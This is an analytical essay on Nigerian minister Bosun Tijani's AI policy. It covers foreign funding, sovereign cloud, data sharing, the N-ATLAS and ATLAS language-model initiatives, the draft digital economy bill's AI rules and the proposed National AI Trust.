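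When geopolitique.eu asked how Google's and Microsoft's contributions would benefit Nigeria, Tijani answered that the money supports a local community. Most of Google's contribution of about $1.7 million was for academic researchers and training, with a little for start-ups, and the results were meant to fit into the AI Collective. Within the Collective, Lagos Business School leads on research and education, and Data Science Nigeria supports start-ups. Once enough people are working on AI, Tijani hopes to attract support for them from many sources.

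This is a fair defence when it comes to skills, because a researcher trained with Google's money keeps the training if Google leaves. Having several funders also makes it harder for any one of them to set the agenda. The defence is weaker for computing power, which has to be paid for every month. The sums can also be tiny. TechCabal's *Mr Tijani Goes to Abuja* expressed puzzlement that he would attend the launch of an AI fund worth 100 million naira, about $61,000.

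Tijani later conceded, at GITEX in 2025, that relying on donors was not sustainable, but he asked where the government would find millions of dollars of its own. He suggested that Nigeria might need to combine its own development with open-source contributions, and pointed to India, which has built local models while attracting outside collaborators. On the podcast he asked the telecoms company MTN to help pay for data collection in other African countries, and its chief executive accepted.

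The government's longer-term answer to rented computing is a sovereign cloud, meaning data storage and processing under Nigeria's own control. In 2026 it unveiled a cloud policy and regulatory frameworks for a sovereign cloud. How much control this brings will depend on what counts as sovereign. An American-owned data centre in Lagos would keep the data in Nigeria, but American law can compel the company to hand over data it stores abroad. Since the policy relies on private investors, foreign cloud companies are obvious candidates. Canice's *Nigeria Pushes Sovereign AI Agenda at GITEX 2026* reports that Akume described the policy's purpose at the event as connecting investment with skills and government demand, a broader aim than keeping foreign companies out.

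### The records the ministries keep to themselves

Nigerian government agencies would have to share their data before anyone could train a model on all of it. *Government data silos threaten Nigeria's AI ambitions* (Eleanya, 2026) reports that eight major agencies hold some of the most valuable data on citizens but exchange little of it.

Tijani agrees with this criticism. In 2024 he named data sharing between federal agencies as one of the things he wanted to be remembered for. Such sharing requires a new law and the president's approval. President Tinubu withheld approval from a related proposal after somebody reportedly bought Tijani's own national identification number for 100 naira, or about six US cents. TechCabal concluded from this that data protection has to come before databases are linked.

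That seems right for identity and banking records, which nobody should put into a language model. But it doesn't explain the delay with the television archive, which belongs to one state broadcaster, or with old statistical reports and farming manuals. Tijani tends to talk about government data as a single store. He could probably get further by starting with the parts that contain no private information.

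### National, continental or by subject?

In February 2024 Tijani wanted each country to set a strong direction, with broad regional oversight. He told African Business that a country builds capacity by working out its own position and strategy, and that a continental approach might leave African countries without "localised expertise".

By October he also wanted cooperation organised by subject. He disliked the competition over who would harmonise AI policy in Africa, and preferred to bring together the best African experts on each subject, wherever they lived. On ethics, for instance, he thought countries should unite behind UNESCO's existing work.

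N-ATLAS then gave him something to share with other African countries. On the September 2025 podcast he explained that the N stands for Nigeria and that a country such as Sierra Leone could have an "S-Atlas" by collecting its own data with Awarri's framework. In July 2026 he announced a continental version, the ATLAS Network, and complained that modern AI meaningfully supports fewer than 2% of Africa's languages. Nigeria alone has over 500, and N-ATLAS can write in three of them as well as English. A day later the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined GSMA, Awarri and three other organisations in launching ATLAS Umoja AI, which is meant to share data and expertise and complement national programmes.

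These positions are mostly compatible. Each country keeps its own data and trains its own people, and they share the software and specialist knowledge. His 2024 warning was about losing expertise, not cooperation as such.

Tijani said on the podcast that Awarri "was able to build the framework" and that other countries can now "get on with collecting their data", according to Extensia. If that is all they do, the expertise will be concentrated in Lagos, and Sierra Leone will depend on Nigeria in much the way Tijani doesn't want Nigeria to depend on California. He also objected to the race to harmonise African AI, but is now promoting a continental scheme that grew out of his own ministry's model.

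GSMA's principle of collaborating and avoiding "duplicating siloed LLMs" conflicts with the S-Atlas idea, which would give every country a model with its own initial. People speak Yoruba in Benin as well as Nigeria, so building a second Yoruba model there would waste scarce money. But if Benin only contributes recordings to the Nigerian model, it will have no more engineers than before, which is what Tijani said in 2024 he feared.

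## How does he weigh the risks of AI, and who does he think should write the rules?

In November 2023, Nigeria signed a declaration at Bletchley Park warning that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic harm if people misuse them or cannot control them. The signatories agreed to study those risks together and develop policies in proportion to them, but took on no legal obligations. Kenya and Rwanda were the only other African signatories, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*.

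In his speech at the summit, Tijani called AI a "historical opportunity" to spread knowledge for global development, then said that countries must keep in mind the need to develop it safely, ethically and inclusively. Three months later he was blunter, telling African Business that there are "serious safety issues that we can't compromise on" because people can use AI to "pull nations down". But he also said that Africans "can't be too scared of it" to use it for good.

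Those two positions can conflict in practice. Suppose a company offers Nigerian clinics a diagnostic tool that nobody has tested on Nigerian patients. Refusing to compromise on safety would mean waiting for a trial, while not being too scared would mean using the tool right away. It isn't clear from his remarks how he would decide.

### The harms he talks about

Tijani gave no example of AI pulling a nation down. The worry is plausible in Nigeria, since a 2026 study looked at armed groups there that use chatbots.

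He told geopolitique.eu that older people suffer most from the spread of digital technology, and described parents, aunts and uncles who share AI-made content on Facebook without realising what it is. His remedy is mostly education. The ministry's digital literacy programme uses online tools and television to teach people how to protect their identity, bank online safely and recognise AI-made content, and the ministry was considering radio too. He also wants journalists to understand AI well enough to explain it, and said this emphasis on the media set Nigeria's AI strategy apart from most others. He thinks laws should support people, but that people who understand AI can protect themselves better than laws alone could.

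Lessons in spotting fakes may not last. In 2024 Tijani spoke of content that was "visibly" made by AI. By July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was warning that a machine-enabled lie can persuade as effectively as the truth, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening of its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The advice about identity and banking should last longer, because someone who checks with the bank before sending money doesn't need to know whether the voice on the phone was real.

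The third harm he names is misuse of personal data. He thinks Nigerian civil society groups focus too much on monitoring the government, when African governments often buy their technology from private companies that also need monitoring. This is a good point, though as a minister he would benefit if these groups paid less attention to the government.

He seldom, if ever, discusses the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI systems, although the declaration Nigeria signed covers it. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide". Tijani may see little point in raising the risk, because Nigeria doesn't train frontier models and can't do much about how other countries train them. But the reason he gave African Business for joining global talks on AI, that "once it is built, it is going to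 affect all of us", applies equally to this risk.

### Should the debate start from value?

When geopolitique.eu pointed out that more than 100 UN members had no part in the main agreements on AI, Tijani replied that rich countries built AI and already see what it does for productivity. Their debate has therefore moved on to safety and ethics, he said, and governments in poorer countries decide that it isn't about them and don't take AI seriously. He argued that it would be much easier to talk to these governments about governing AI if the discussion started from its value to society.

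Other African governments share some of this outlook. At the Geneva meeting, Gabon's digital minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, argued that AI could benefit developing countries disproportionately because it can organise knowledge that nobody has written down in a structured form. Tijani is probably right that a finance minister with a small budget will ask what AI is for before asking how to regulate it.

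But his account of why countries were missing is doubtful. Britain chose the guests at Bletchley, so most governments were absent because they were not invited. The UN meeting in Geneva was open to every member state, and about 170 countries had collected their badges, according to the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, the transcript of one of its sessions. The attention to safety did not keep them away, even though Guterres put it first among his four priorities and called for companies to prove that an AI system is safe before children can use it. However, attending does not show that a country would pass a law, and the programme also gave plenty of time to the benefits.

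Poorer countries have also acted on safety for their own reasons. Two months before Bletchley, Kenya stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs, from signing up new customers while it investigated privacy and security concerns. Kenya had no AI law and, as Condia reported, relied on older legislation such as its 2019 data protection act. Tijani's relatives on Facebook are also at risk, whether or not AI has made any Nigerian farm more productive.

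Who decides to use an AI system seems to determine whether putting value first delays protection. When a health ministry buys a diagnostic tool, the tool's value depends on its accuracy, so asking about value leads fairly naturally to testing. But the Nigerian government doesn't decide whether people use a foreign chatbot or see faked videos on social media, so if it waits to be convinced of AI's value before regulating, it will regulate late.

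The international summits have moved closer to Tijani's position. The Bletchley summit focused on safety, while the India summit of February 2026 shifted the emphasis towards adoption. This change may keep more governments interested, but it doesn't show that they will protect anyone.

### Copying Europe, and who should pay

Tijani told geopolitique.eu that he had heard ministers say the EU's AI Act was good enough for Africa and only needed adapting. The act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts heavier duties on systems that pose greater risks. He said that adapting the EU's act misses "the local nuances", and that Nigeria, Kenya or South Sudan can't outsource their thinking about AI to a country in the North. He wants governments to involve doctors when they write rules for medical AI, and teachers when they write rules for AI in schools.

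He didn't say which parts of the European law would be wrong for Nigeria. An example would have made his objection to copying it much stronger. He could have said, for instance, that a law that depends on a well-staffed regulator in every country would work badly where there isn't one.

The interviewer then raised the idea that the few rich countries producing AI should pay for others to regulate it, just as some argue that polluting countries should compensate poor ones for climate damage. Tijani answered that nations have no choice but to regulate. He said partnerships can help, but if poorer countries treat AI as a matter of charity, they won't give it priority and will keep begging the North to pay.

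That answers a slightly different question, because charging a foreign company for the work its product creates for Nigerian regulators is compensation, not charity. At Bletchley he also welcomed the British-led programme, which aimed, among other things, to help at least ten countries write regulatory frameworks for AI, according to the UK government. His objection makes more sense if it is to depending on foreign money rather than to accepting any.

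In 2026 he also became a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission. His appointment isn't very surprising, since ITU convened the commission and he chairs ITU's council. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and the technology billionaire Marc Benioff chair the commission, and its more than 40 members include heads of government, ministers and chief executives. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *Honourable Minister, Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Joins AI for Good Global Commission* quotes him as saying that the benefits of AI must be "accessible to all countries and all people". He also spoke of AI that is "trusted" and "inclusive", but named no particular harm. The commission gives him access to powerful people but cannot make binding rules.

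### Regulation at home

At the BBC and UN town hall in September 2025, Nthanda Maduwi argued against rushing "to regulate what we have not created or do not understand". Otherwise, she said, regulation becomes a matter of writing proposals for donor money. According to Africa Renewal, Morocco's digital minister replied that AI isn't local, so a country that uses foreign tools needs rules even if it makes no tools of its own. Tijani reportedly agreed with the minister, and in the 2024 interview he said "we have to regulate; we have to govern."

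He also wants regulation to leave room for new businesses. Before the London meeting on the National AI Trust in June 2026, he called for frameworks "capable of balancing innovation with public interest", according to Warwick Business School.

The digital economy bill that his ministry proposed in 2024 is the clearest guide to what this might mean in practice. The Nigerian National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) has a chapter on AI. It covers any person or organisation that develops, sells or runs an AI system for use in Nigeria, including public bodies and companies abroad. The bill calls them "artificial intelligence agents", a term that here does not refer to software.

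These organisations must assess the impact of their systems, keep records that an outsider can audit, tell users about a system's limits and allow human intervention where people's rights are at serious risk. The duties vary with the risk of the system and the "technical and economic capacity" of whoever runs it. This helps start-ups, but a faulty medical tool is just as dangerous when a poor company makes it.

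Like the European act, the bill is based on risk, but it doesn't set any risk levels. A regulatory agency may create them later, with the minister's approval, after considering factors such as how severe and reversible the harm is, how autonomous the system is and whether it affects vulnerable groups. Nothing in the chapter singles out frontier models, though the agency could use the autonomy criterion to cover them. The agency may also order audits and suspend systems that pose serious or imminent risks.

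Fines can reach 10 million naira (less than $10,000) or 2% of the organisation's annual revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be trivial for a foreign company that offers a free chatbot and earns almost nothing in Nigeria. The EU's act, by contrast, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst violations. The Nigerian agency could also order the company to compensate victims and hand over its profits from the violation, and courts could award damages, which might matter more than the fine.

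Tijani's interest in start-ups shows most clearly in the part on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. Priority goes to Nigerian-registered start-ups and to projects that do their research locally, serve neglected groups or address problems in fields such as health and farming. Participants must still report incidents and meet the basic requirements on safety, data protection, consumer rights and national security. Their exemptions expire when the trial ends. The trials are a sensible way to learn about a new system before it is widely used, provided the agency has enough staff to supervise them.

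The bill would give the minister a lot of influence. He would approve the risk levels and could issue general policy directions that the agency would have to follow. His July 2026 order to suspend new internet rules left open whether such directions are binding, and the bill would settle that for matters under this law. Doctors and teachers would have no guaranteed say. The agency "may" publish draft regulations and invite comments but doesn't have to, which is a strange gap given how much Tijani stresses including them.

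In July 2026 Shuaib Salisu, chair of the Senate's committee on ICT and cybersecurity, said the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). Five months later, and nearly two years after Tijani's original target, it does not appear to have become law. Salisu also said the Senate had amended the bill again in 2026 to match a UN convention on cybercrime, and that it sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories. The 2025 text has no such list, so either the amendments added one or he was describing what the agency is expected to do.

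### What applies in the meantime

Until the bill passes, Nigeria has no binding law specific to AI, though the Nigeria Data Protection Commission can act on personal data. In *Ambition without architecture*, Ochube (2026) argued that the lack of such a law is bound to cause growing harm. Alakitan and Makinde published a critique of the country's ethical guidelines in 2025.

The National AI Strategy is a plan, so no one can sue a company for breaking it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policies, says the strategy includes an AI Ethics Expert Group and a national framework for assessing the ethics of AI systems. The strategy's other parts cover infrastructure, skills, adoption and governance.

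Alimi (2026) reports in *NITDA calls for local technology development to strengthen AI trust* that in November 2026 the agency called for domestic technology, deliberate investment and responsible innovation to build public trust in AI. But local ownership can't replace rules, because a Nigerian company can misuse data as easily as a foreign one.

Nigeria ranked 38th in the world and first in Africa in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI. The ranking is useful for comparing countries, but it doesn't show where Nigerians can complain if an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan.

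### The National AI Trust

Tijani's most original proposal is the National AI Trust. The cabinet approved it in February 2025 to raise money for AI research and business, oversee the ethical use of AI, and guide policy. It was to have ten AI experts and two ministers, Tijani and the science minister, according to ITEdgeNews' *Nigeria Approves Nigeria Universal Communication Access Project and AI Trust*.

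It is awkward for one body to both raise money and oversee ethics, because once it has persuaded investors to back a Nigerian AI company, it will be reluctant to announce that the company's product discriminates against people. Other organisations do both by using separate staff, but nobody has yet explained how the Trust would.

Later in 2025 Tijani announced that Aigboje Aig-Imoukhuede, chairman of the financial group Access Holdings, had agreed to join the Trust, as Blueprint's *FG appoints Aigboje Aig-Imoukhuede into National AI Trust* reported. The ministry then held meetings on how the Trust should work, over two days in London in June 2026, in Lagos on July 29 and in Abuja on August 4. The questions in Lagos and Abuja included how to choose members in a way the public would accept, which it would have been better to settle before choosing Aig-Imoukhuede.

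Those two later meetings are the main visible progress since London. CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body "being established under a presidential directive", but gives no opening date, budget or list of members. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*, an entry in a database of technology policies, lists it as "under deliberation".

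Tijani said in London that "this has never been done before", according to Warwick Business School. That is wrong as a general claim, because Britain had an AI Council of outside experts from 2019, and Abu Dhabi set up a council in 2024 to guide AI policy, research and investment. Nigeria may be the first to put fundraising, ethical oversight and policy advice in one national body that is separate from government, but only if the body is in fact separate. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025), a description supplied by Nigeria's contact point, repeats the claim to be first and lists the two ministers as members.

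### Could it be independent?

By June 2026 the plan was for the Trust to be separate from the government. It is unclear whether the two ministers will keep their seats. They could attend without voting, which would keep the Trust informed without letting them control it.

The people designing it are close to Tijani. His ministry convened the meetings, and he told participants in Abuja what the ministry required of them. His old company, CcHUB, leads the research and design, and its managing director framed the working sessions. The money comes from the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity. Its *Co-creation Hub Limited* lists a one-year grant of $150,000 in 2026, which covers both the Trust's framework and a plan to finance 3MTT. The foundation also gave CcHUB, a for-profit company, $200,000 in 2024 to support the ministry's work on broadband.

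None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. CcHUB knows the field, and an outside grant is less likely to come with instructions from a Nigerian politician. But Tijani's former company is designing the body that will oversee his AI policy, so he should expect questions. Publishing how the company got the job would help answer them. Tijani also warned against begging the North to pay for AI governance, so it is awkward that an American foundation is paying for this work.

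The organisers know that the Trust's independence is a problem. In London, Kalina Staykova, a Warwick academic, spoke about how the Trust could stay independent, and the later meetings discussed financial independence and legal longevity. The published accounts don't include any agreed answers to these questions.

Tijani says the Trust will outlast the present government if it can "demonstrate impact and show its value". That might help it survive, but an overseer sometimes has to be unpopular, and a body that must keep proving its worth to politicians has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Fixed terms for members, several years of guaranteed funding and a law that a new president couldn't quickly cancel would protect it better. The digital economy bill would have been an obvious place for some of these protections, but the AI chapter in its 2025 text doesn't mention the Trust.
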